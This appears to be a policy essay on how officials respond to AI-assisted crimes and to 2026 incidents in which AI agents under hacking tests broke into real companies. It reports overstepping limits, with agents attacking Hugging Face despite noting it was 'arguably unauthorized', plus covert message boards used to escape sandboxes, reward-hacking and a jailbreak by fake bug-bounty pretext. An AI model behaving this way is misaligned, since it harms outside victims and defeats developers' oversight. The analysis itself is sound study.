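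The response reached the second of the five levels, inquiry. Axios reported that Ogles suggested his subcommittee might form a working group. Members of Congress disagreed on how to treat the culprit. President Trump had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China, and Magaziner and another Democrat, Shri Thanedar, spent much of their time objecting.

### Crimes by people nobody could name

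Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported that an unknown attacker had stolen 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican public bodies, including the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and several state governments. The data included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. That figure exceeds Mexico's population, so it can't be a count of living taxpayers.

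The findings came from Gambit Security, an Israeli company that had discovered some of the attacker's conversations with Claude. The attacker claimed to be looking for security flaws in return for a legitimate reward. Claude objected when he also wanted to delete the records of his actions, because an honest tester has no reason to hide them. The attacker then stopped conversing and gave Claude a detailed plan. Claude went on to run thousands of commands on government networks, though it still refused some requests.

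Those involved disagreed about much of this. Gambit said that ChatGPT had also advised the attacker, while OpenAI said its models had refused. The electoral institute said it had found no break-in, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. Gambit published its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial reason to make them sound important. But Anthropic investigated the claims, banned the accounts and accepted that the attacker had got past Claude's safeguards.

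According to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, Gambit published its full technical report on April 10, 2026. In it, Gambit put the number of organisations breached at nine and the length of the campaign at about seven weeks, from late December to mid-February. Gambit had delayed the report to give the victims more time to respond, so details of the theft emerged in instalments after it was over.

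The case also complicates the division between misuse and misalignment, because a criminal started the operation but the model apparently proposed a more dangerous one. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) cites a finding by the security firm Dragos that Claude identified a water utility's physical control systems as a valuable target, although the attackers had not set out to reach them. The essay calls the breach wildly under-reported.

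The Mexican government's public response was minimal. The national digital agency called cybersecurity a priority but did not comment on the breaches. In December, officials had announced an investigation of various breaches, but Claims Journal could not establish whether it concerned this attack. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) describes pressure on the authorities themselves to adopt stricter controls on access to their networks. An agency in that position has little to gain from publicity, because it can't name the thief and any complaint about the AI company invites questions about its own security.

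Another crime by an unknown culprit drew even less attention. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), published on July 1, 2026, described what the security company Sysdig considered the first documented ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. Ransomware attackers make a victim's data unreadable and demand money to restore it. This agent got into a server, reached another organisation's database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases.

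Sysdig had good evidence that AI was involved. The attacker's code contained running explanations of its purpose, which people rarely write in code they will use only once. After one failed login, the agent diagnosed the problem and fixed it in 31 seconds. Sysdig counted more than 600 separate pieces of code, many adapted to what had just gone wrong.

It knew much less about the human. Clark could not see the operator's instructions to the agent and did not identify the AI model. The payment address in the ransom note matched an example in public Bitcoin documentation, so either the criminal controlled that account or the agent had reproduced the address from its training data. The agent also failed to save the key needed to restore the data. A careful extortionist would want a working payment address and a key to sell, so some of the damage may have gone beyond what the operator intended.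 But crude criminals sometimes destroy data and demand payment anyway.

Clark's recommendations were all for people who run computer systems: install updates, change default passwords, keep databases off the public internet and watch for suspicious activity. No criminal or model had been identified, so there was nobody to arrest and no developer to question. There appears to have been no official response on any of the five levels.

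### When officials turned to the developer

Officials reacted very differently to sexualised images made with Grok. Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women in ordinary photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The users who requested the images were the human culprits, and AI's role was obvious because Grok posted many of the images publicly under its own name.

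Elon Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. This put the blame on users, much as Union Carbide had blamed a saboteur for the Bhopal disaster. It worked poorly for Musk because xAI had promoted Grok as less restricted than its rivals and could stop the images by changing the product, which it did in stages during January.

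Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened formal investigations, and California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop producing the images. The British government also brought into force a law making it a crime to create such images without consent, so Britain was pursuing both users and the company.

The European Union then banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed amendments to simplify the EU's AI Act and postpone some of its duties. The proposal contained no such ban, but the European Parliament and national governments added one after the Grok scandal. The amendments became law in July 2026, and the ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, applied from December 2. Campaigners had objected to such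 apps for years, and the scandal made the issue urgent when a bill that could include a ban was already under consideration.

Violent crimes have also led officials to confront a chatbot's developer. In February 2026, an attacker in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed eight people, most of them at a school, and then died. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence. Employees had discussed warning the police, but the company had decided against it.

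Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI representatives to Ottawa, and the company promised to refer more such cases to the police. There was little public evidence that ChatGPT had helped with the attack, but officials were angry about what the company had known. The record of the banned account therefore had much the same effect as the leaked memo in the invoice case. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. The accused gunman had allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice.

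### Coercion before any known crime

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released only days earlier (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The department acted without any public evidence of a serious crime.

Under American export controls, giving technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the order covered all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no practical way to separate users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

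The government did not publish the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* relies on Anthropic's account. According to that account, officials were worried about reported ways to bypass, or "jailbreak", the controls that prevent misuse of the models. The administration lifted the ban less than three weeks later, and ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) also linked the ban to cybersecurity.

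Neither the government nor Anthropic pointed to a major attack with the two models, so on this evidence, fear of misuse was enough for the government to coerce a developer. This is enforcement, the third level of response. It supports Schubert's argument about sleepwalk bias, because officials acted on a disaster they could imagine without waiting for one to happen.

The order concerned only foreigners, though a method of getting past safeguards works just as well for an American criminal. Officials either thought of the likely culprit as foreign or used the legal power that was quickest to apply, and probably both. The administration also had a bad relationship with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of Claude. Without the text of the order, nobody outside the government can say how much that dispute mattered,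 or whether officials would have contacted a friendlier company informally instead.

### What separates the strong responses from the weak

Five of the six cases in the table had a human culprit, yet the responses to them ranged from nothing to a new law.

| Case | Human culprit | Victims the public could see | Company within reach | Legal power available | Highest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
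| GTG-1002 | Chinese state group | No | Yes, but officials treated it as a witness | None used publicly | Inquiry |
| Mexican breach | Unknown | No | Developers based abroad | Ordinary criminal law | Attention |
| JadePuffer | Unknown | No | No, because the model was unknown | Ordinary criminal law | None apparent |
| Grok images | Many users | Yes | Yes | Online safety and privacy laws | Binding rules |
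| Tumbler Ridge | Attacker, who died | Yes | Yes | No duty to warn police | Inquiry |
| June 2026 order | None identified | No | Yes | Export controls | Enforcement |

Political responses seem to depend more on how visible the victims are than on how many people are affected. The Mexican breach may have affected more people than the Grok images did, but few of its victims had a reason to write to a politician. A Mexican taxpayer may never learn that a stranger has copied her records, and Gambit did not know what the attacker had done with the identities he collected. A woman who finds a fake picture of herself online, by contrast, knows what has happened to her and can show the picture to a reporter, or at least describe it.

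Officials can direct their anger at a company within their reach. The company doesn't have to be domestic, since European regulators acted against an American company that did business in Europe. But officials also have to see the company as responsible. Anthropic reported GTG-1002 itself, named an enemy and explained what it had done to stop the operation. xAI learned about Grok's images when everybody else did, and its first response was to limit the feature to paying customers. Self-reporting may therefore protect a developer from blame, which gives developers a reason to disclose misuse. Unfortunately, it also means that the developer is the first to explain what caused the incident.

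Whether officials already had a legal remedy best explains how far they went. The deaths at Tumbler Ridge were a far worse harm than a jailbreak, but OpenAI had no clear duty under Canadian law to warn police, so the minister could only summon the company and extract promises from it. By contrast, the US Commerce Department could use existing export controls to make Anthropic switch off two models within a day. In 2024, an old telephone law likewise made quick enforcement possible over the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire.

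Six cases are too few to measure these influences separately, and they include only crimes that reporters and researchers noticed. They do show that a malicious human is not enough to make a government act. Misuse could still draw more of a response than misalignment on average, but whether the next AI-assisted crime leads to regulation may depend on who can see the victims and which official has the power to act.

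### How a culprit absorbs the blame

A crime committed with AI can make people want action but still not affect AI development, because a human culprit gives them other ways to respond. Police can look for the criminal, and victims can improve their defences. If the criminal works for another country, politicians can also compete harder with that country. Each response is reasonable, and none requires developers to change how they train or release models.

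At the hearing on GTG-1002, Brecheen argued that even if American developers stopped such attacks on their own models, the attackers would find the technology elsewhere. Morgan Luttrell thought the United States could not stop developing AI, because everyone else would continue. On this reasoning, an attack with an American model is a reason to build more American models. A foreign culprit is therefore worse than an ordinary criminal for anyone who wants limits on AI, because ordinary crime doesn't give people a reason to win a technological race.

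Members of Congress kept this focus in 2026. A source told CyberScoop that members of both parties concentrated on preserving the American advantage in computing power during a closed briefing on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. They also asked whether the government was using the model.

Developers have an interest in encouraging this view, and Anthropic did so openly. In its report on GTG-1002, it defended the continued development of models that people can misuse on such a scale by arguing that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. Its investigators had used Claude to analyse the attack. The argument has some force, because defenders outnumber attackers and can use AI to find and repair flaws first. But developers could make it after almost any crime, citing a failed attack as evidence that the defences work and a successful one as evidence that defenders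 need a better model.

The best reply to the complaint that a culprit absorbs the blame is that the culprit really is to blame. A government would have its priorities wrong if it ignored a Chinese intelligence operation in order to lecture the company that reported it. But a developer can also be to blame. After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its systems for detecting cyberattacks, which implies that a developer could have done more. Magaziner's question about minimum safeguards was therefore fair even on the most generous view of the company.

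Officials acted most firmly against developers when there was no single culprit they could prosecute. The Grok images had thousands of culprits, most of them ordinary users. The Tumbler Ridge attacker was dead, and the June order concerned crimes that had not happened. The Florida investigation is an exception, because prosecutors had a living defendant and pursued OpenAI as well. The lack of a known culprit does not by itself lead officials to pursue developers, as the Mexican breach and JadePuffer showed.

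The public may be less easily distracted than politicians. In an experiment by Jungherr and colleagues, reading about deceptive election campaigns raised support for halting AI. But the participants had not heard a senator say that a halt would benefit China, which they would hear in a real crisis.

### An engineered pandemic and an attack on infrastructure

Advocates of halting frontier AI development published a framework in 2026 for judging future warning signs. They asked whether an event would be likely, early enough to act on, vivid, sudden and unexpected. They also asked whether people would attribute it to AI, whether it would provoke hostility to further AI development, which they call backlash, and whether somebody would have a suitable policy ready. Misuse can be vivid and sudden but still fail on attribution or backlash.

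Suppose a terrorist used an AI model to design a pathogen that killed millions of people. The model's role would be so hard to trace that proof might come years later, after governments had decided how to respond.

Even perfect attribution might not produce a backlash against AI. Scientists would be using AI to design vaccines and track the disease, so the public would see it as helping. Governments would probably spend money on stockpiles, air filtration and checks on companies that make DNA to order, but they might not keep this up for long. Although COVID-19 caused an estimated 15 to 35 million excess deaths, governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. A severe outbreak could also leave them too busy to regulate AI while developers kept working on it.

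The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, are a small precedent for how governments might respond to a pandemic made with AI. The FBI did not publicly identify its suspect, a scientist at an army laboratory, until 2008. By then Congress had tightened the rules on who could handle dangerous pathogens and committed $5.6 billion to medical countermeasures, and the government had paid for more laboratories to study such pathogens. The government therefore responded at the highest level, with money and institutions, before it named a suspect, but much of that response expanded research that resembled the source of the attack. A pandemic made with AI could similarly lead governments to expand the use of AI in biology.

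An attack on infrastructure would be easier to attribute to AI. Investigators could notice that the attacker worked faster than any person could, or an AI developer might find the operation in its records. Because AI agents are now widely available, people may also assume without evidence that the attackers used one, and that assumption could be enough to prompt a political response.

Whether the public would care depends on what stops working. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, but the power returned within hours and few people outside cybersecurity remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution and paid a $4.4 million ransom, and drivers queued for petrol. A Louisiana congressman was still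 citing the episode four years later at the GTG-1002 hearing.

The official response to the Colonial attack shows where blame would probably go if AI had helped. Within weeks, the Transportation Security Administration issued binding security rules for pipeline operators, and the Justice Department recovered part of the ransom. This response was strong and fairly quick at the third and fourth levels, but it targeted criminals and their potential victims. A similar response to an AI-assisted attack would do nothing about an AI agent that misbehaved by itself, although it would make pipelines safer from one, because the same defenses work against both.

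Backlash might come from repeated attacks instead of a single disaster. If power cuts and fuel shortages continued after companies had bought AI defences, people could lose faith in the promise that better models would protect them. But it is just as plausible that people would get used to frequent attacks.

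## July to September 2026: AI models break into other organisations

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems over a weekend. It looked like another crime by an unidentified culprit. The disclosure referred throughout to an unknown "attacker", and Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was a group of its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face.

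Within two weeks of this news, officials from both parties were demanding explanations from OpenAI, and some were accusing it of misconduct. If politicians respond mainly to human malice, the news should have calmed them, because there was no longer a criminal to blame.

### The test and the break-in

The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure that it ran the models without the filters that normally stop them from attempting dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal server.

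The agents got out through that server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, traces the trouble back to May. Agents in training had begun using the server as a message board, leaving files there for one another, and had found ways to reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed the server, but the managers who dealt with the crash did not know about the message board. Engineers rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the board. The company then resumed its hacking tests, and by July 8 the agents had a new board.

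Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these 198. Agents that were stuck began looking for solutions elsewhere, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find them. On July 10 an agent found passwords for Hugging Face accounts left exposed online. Over the next few days, agents used these passwords and some previously unknown flaws to get deep into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, according to an outside investigation that Kapko cites in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026).

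Most of the agents already had the hidden codes from a different shortcut. They continued with the break-in because they had read that the scoring program would also check how they had solved the task. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

OpenAI described the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". No human told them to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI had asked its models to hack, whereas the haulage firm in the invented invoice case had asked its agent to pay bills. At least one of OpenAI's agents recorded in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and carried on.

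The known damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but had not tampered with the company's public models. OpenAI later found that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services, taken over a customer's application at the cloud company Modal, and copied some private test data from Hugging Face to a public page.

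Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, in the week of July 13, and had already stopped it when the two companies made contact. OpenAI's security team received an alert about suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. In its first disclosure, OpenAI said that its team had discovered the activity "internally", which was accurate but left out that Hugging Face had published an account of the attack three days before the alert.

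### Five days with an unknown attacker

Between July 16 and July 21, the public knew about the break-in but not whose models were responsible, and readers would have taken it for misuse. Hugging Face thought that the attacker had either got past a commercial model's safeguards or used a freely available model that had none. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the incident as a glimpse of a future in which defenders use AI to stop "adversaries' AI tools".

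This makes the incident a rough natural experiment. Between July 20 and July 22, only the explanation for the harm changed, from an unknown criminal to a known company whose models had acted unprompted. Two members of Congress unveiled a bill the day after OpenAI's disclosure, and the letters to OpenAI followed. By contrast, officials appear to have done nothing about JadePuffer, a ransomware attack that Sysdig had described two weeks earlier and whose operator and AI model remained unknown.

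The comparison has weaknesses. Five days is a short time for Congress to act, and OpenAI is so famous that almost any news about it gets attention. A machine that attacks a company unprompted may also be more frightening than a hacker. But if officials responded because of that fear, it counts against the claim that misuse is the stronger warning sign.

### From a model that escaped to a company that "unleashed" it

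In the first headlines, the model was the culprit. On July 22 the German broadcaster DW published a report by Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. OpenAI described the event more like a technical fault. It wrote that its models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and it listed the flaws it was helping to repair. The public could therefore see the model as either a wrongdoer or a faulty product, as the original claim predicts when there is no human culprit.

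Some officials did treat the event mainly as a technical lesson. GovTechReview's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) reported on July 27 that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, had responded by urging organisations to deploy AI agents carefully. Much like Sysdig's advice after JadePuffer, this was advice for people who run computer systems.

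On August 3 the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, announced that they had asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee's *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026)). In their letter, dated July 31, they described models "escaping a testing environment and autonomously attacking Hugging Face", and faulted OpenAI for having "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity" (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)).

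Ogles and Ramirez also treated part of the incident as a question about misuse. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial AI models had refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker planning one. Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own computers instead. The two members wanted to discuss how safeguards against misuse can hinder defenders while failing to stop attackers. This was a sensible question, but it had little to do with why OpenAI's models had carried out the attack.

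On the same day, 15 state attorneys general wrote a much angrier letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). All 15 were Republicans, according to the technology news site The Next Web. They wrote that OpenAI had "unleashed an experimental artificial intelligence model" and accused the company of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct". The word "unleashed" suggests that OpenAI released the model, although the company had meant to contain it.

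The attorneys general supported the accusation by listing warnings they thought OpenAI had missed. News reports had described an agent that left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's controls. In some earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected. The attorneys general were arguing that somebody should have foreseen the event, which would move it out of the accidental cell of Deborah Stone's table.

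They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 kinds of records and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and warned of penalties if it lost evidence that might be needed in a lawsuit. They also asked it to stop all tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show it was able to run them safely. Stopping these tests would have prevented this break-in, but OpenAI would also have known less about what a criminal could do with its models.

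The two letters became public within hours of each other, so timing can't explain why one was so much harsher. The senders' jobs probably explain more. A congressional subcommittee that wants a briefing has a reason to be polite, while an attorney general sues companies and needs a defendant. Three weeks later, Alabama's attorney general repeated the word "unleashed" in a press release announcing a subpoena to OpenAI (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

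Democrats in Congress soon began to use the language of fault too. On August 10, 29 of them, led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, sent OpenAI a letter with 23 numbered questions (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They raised "potential negligence" and called for a full investigation of "OpenAI's culpability". They also asked why the agent had acquired the objective that led it to Hugging Face, what the test had rewarded, and whether OpenAI had expected models to cheat. These questions were about how OpenAI trained and tested its models, so it could not close the matter by deleting a few lines of instructions, as xAI had done with Grok.

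OpenAI replied on August 31. Two days later Casar called the reply "insufficient" because the company had not released its logs. He blamed "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices" (a sandbox is the isolated environment in which a developer runs a model), in effect treating the problem as a bug for which OpenAI was responsible.

### How "reckless" entered the story

The accusation grew stronger after OpenAI published its detailed account on August 26. On September 9 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions. According to Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, Hawley called the company "reckless" for not taking more drastic action once its researchers knew that agents had gone rogue.

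Hawley's evidence came from OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, compared the charge with the company's timeline. An agent used the message board on May 12, a team saw signs of trouble in late May, the tests resumed in July, and the security alert came on July 19. By publishing this timeline, OpenAI had in effect released its own version of the leaked memo in the invented invoice case.

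It is less clear whether the timeline shows recklessness, which means taking a known risk. OpenAI says that the managers who restarted the tests in July were not on the team that saw the message board in May, and that these managers had not understood what had happened. If so, no single person may have known enough to be reckless. But a company that fails to pass a warning along can still be to blame, as the supplier of the Three Mile Island reactor found in 1979. Hawley also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details, so outsiders could not check its account.

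On the same day, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent a separate letter that relied on newer evidence. Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. He also cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had limited the outside investigators to data from one week. He described the agents' activity as a "rogue operation" that could be a federal crime, and accused OpenAI of taking steps that "prioritize the performance and profit" of its models over public safety. Another Democrat, Chris Van Hollen, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

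The attorneys general, like Blumenthal, blamed greed, and their letter opened with a promise to protect people from those who put profits before safety. Bigman and colleagues had traced the outrage deficit mainly to the lack of a visible bad motive, and officials from both parties now supplied one. People could accept this motive without believing that OpenAI wanted to steal from Hugging Face, as long as they believed that its eagerness for better models had kept it from monitoring the ones it had.

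Hawley and Blumenthal both still used the word "rogue" while blaming OpenAI, so seeing the AI as having a bad character did not compete with the search for a culprit in the way the original claim supposes. Kneer and Christen's participants partly excused the general behind an AI pilot, but to the senators, OpenAI looked worse the more dangerous its AI sounded.

Some Democrats also blamed the government. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* reported that a group of senators cited the incident in a letter to the administration and wrote that the federal government "cannot be passive". Opposition politicians usually have a reason to blame the government, but the letter shows that several parties can be blamed for an incident even when there is no criminal.

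### Similar break-ins at other developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Other disclosures followed.

| Whose models | Made public | How they reached the internet | What they reached |
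|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 21 | They exploited a flaw in an internal server | Hugging Face and accounts on other services |
| Anthropic | July 30 and September 9 | A testing partner's system was connected by mistake | Three organisations, and others in a fourth incident |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, in British government tests | August 4 | Testers gave Anthropic's model access on purpose | Outside accounts and services |
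| Meta | August 5 | The same testing partner's mistake | One company |
| Google | September | During a test by the same partner | Three companies |

The partner was Irregular, which builds hacking tests for several AI developers. Its tests gave the models a fictional company to attack. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository that programmers worldwide use. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude then used that company's passwords to get further in.

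An unreleased Anthropic model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. None of the victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

Meta gave few details, but a spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May (Willison, 2026).

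### Misconfigured tests or misaligned models?

Anthropic first argued that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's alignment (a harness is the software that runs the test). It had told Claude to break into a target without limiting where it could look, and had falsely told it that everything was a simulation without internet access. On this reading, Claude did real damage by attacking the wrong target, but Anthropic should have set up the test more carefully.

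This argument probably explains part of what happened. The unreleased model stopped, as one would expect of a system that had been mistaken about its situation. Anthropic also says that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as it intended.

But the argument does not cover every case. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguished the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from OpenAI's case, in which an agent found its own way out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in the British government's test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions with internet access that the testers had deliberately given it.

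On September 9 Anthropic largely withdrew its first explanation. It now thought it had relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. After a closer study, it concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

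Much of the evidence came from experiments on Mythos 5, the model that had published the booby-trapped package. Throughout the incident it had written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from various points in the record, changing what it could see. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

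The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence, one piece at a time and without the surrounding task. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, so the model could apparently interpret the evidence when it had no task to finish. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

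Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done, no coordination between them, and no goal beyond the task they had been given. In OpenAI's incidents, by contrast, agents worked together through an unauthorised message board and, according to Blumenthal, planned how to avoid detection. Anthropic's finding is somewhat reassuring, but when researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it was more likely to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic had also commissioned METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, to investigate further.

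Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the strongest early case for using the word "misalignment". In *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), they applied it to AI systems that pursue objectives in ways their deployers never intended, such as a model that is asked to remove sorting errors from a list and deletes the whole list. OpenAI's models did something similar on a larger scale. When they could not solve their tasks, they looked for answers to steal.

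Scanlon and Egan also argued that the incident was not a fluke. METR had found that leading models cheated in at least one in six of their successes on its hardest tasks. The UK AI Security Institute had found that every leading model it tested cheated or tried to. If cheating is that common, a better sandbox reduces the damage from a model's misbehaviour but does not change its tendency to misbehave.

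Part of the dispute is about definitions. If misalignment means harm that neither the developer nor the user wanted, all these incidents qualify, including the ones that began with a wrong setting. Google DeepMind's narrower definition requires the system to cause harm knowingly, and the incidents differ on this point. OpenAI's agents recorded doubts about whether they were allowed to attack Hugging Face. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. Mythos 5 may have avoided knowing whether it was causing harm, which makes its case hard to classify under this definition.

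American officials wrote letters without waiting for the cause to be established. On August 7, two days after Meta's disclosure, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester addressed the company's excuse in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026). She put "misconfigurations" in quotation marks and called them "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". Proof that a wrong setting had caused the whole affair would not have changed her verdict, because somebody at a company had chosen the setting or failed to check it.

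### Did repetition raise or dull the response?

Politicians' demands broadened with each new disclosure in early August. Ogles and Ramirez had asked one company for a briefing. Blunt Rochester used the Meta incident to criticise the whole industry's testing and call for federal standards. On August 10 the group led by Casar and Matsui wrote to Anthropic as well as OpenAI (Reuters, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, 2026). In another letter, House Democrats cited both companies' incidents and asked the Speaker to schedule hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on the same day and told them to pause development, according to The Next Web.

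A second incident at a different company helps anyone who wants general rules. If only OpenAI's models had broken out, its rivals could have said that OpenAI was careless. This became much harder to argue once Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins by their own models.

But anger was still directed mainly at OpenAI. The attorneys general wrote to it four days after Anthropic's disclosure and did not mention Anthropic. Hawley and Blumenthal both focused on OpenAI in September. OpenAI's incident was the first to become public and probably the worst, and the victim disclosed it publicly before OpenAI did. Anthropic and Meta could also share the blame with a contractor. Officials may have been responding to these differences rather than losing interest in the later cases.

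Some people who follow AI closely showed signs of weariness. The programmer Simon Willison introduced the Meta story in August with "Stop me if you've heard this one before" (Willison, 2026). After Google's incident, he joked that Gemini had "finally caught up on Felony Bench", as if break-ins were a benchmark on which developers compete. Gwern had expected early failures to be met with this kind of humour, and it appeared within weeks. But a specialist's jokes are weak evidence of how bored politicians or voters were.

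A bigger problem inside the companies may have been that employees had grown used to such incidents. Blumenthal's first question quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that the incident felt like a warning shot to outsiders, but that related incidents had "been happening for a while". If employees had seen agents get past controls many times without serious consequences, a message board on an internal server in May might not have seemed urgent.

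The incidents came to light close together partly because companies were searching for them. Anthropic's earliest case dated from January and Google's from May, but the public heard of neither until after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic missed the January case when it searched in July, and found it only in August while collecting records for METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The political response to one incident can therefore make misalignment seem suddenly more common, because it leads companies to look for cases and gives them a reason to publish what they find.

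That reason is weaker when nobody outside the company is hurt. Scanlon and Egan cite Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who pointed out that companies face more pressure to disclose harm to others than misbehaviour inside their own systems. Scanlon and Egan therefore wanted Congress to make companies report both. A member of the House had introduced a bill on incident reporting in June, so here too a proposal existed before the break-in.

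### The developer as a substitute culprit

The officials who wrote to OpenAI described faulty sandboxes and rogue agents, which fits the original claim. But they cited both as evidence against the company, treating it as the culprit, as they would have treated a criminal in a case of misuse.

OpenAI was unusually well suited to stand in for a human culprit. It identified itself within days of the attack becoming public, it was rich and already distrusted, and it was based in the United States. The victim was a technology company that could work out what had happened and publish the evidence. If the agents had instead broken into a small clinic with no security staff, the clinic might never have learned who had done it. A developer can stand in for a human culprit only if somebody traces the harm to it.

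The letters are also a biased sample of political opinion. A member of Congress who thought the affair was a software fault had no reason to write, so the letters show that the story about a guilty developer appealed to people in both parties, but not that most politicians believed it. Sending one took little effort. On the five-level scale, Congress had reached inquiry by mid-September, and OpenAI had already declined to hand over the logs that Casar requested, without any obvious penalty. Hawley asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" Prosecutors and courts had a harder task than the letter writers, because they needed a law that the company had broken.

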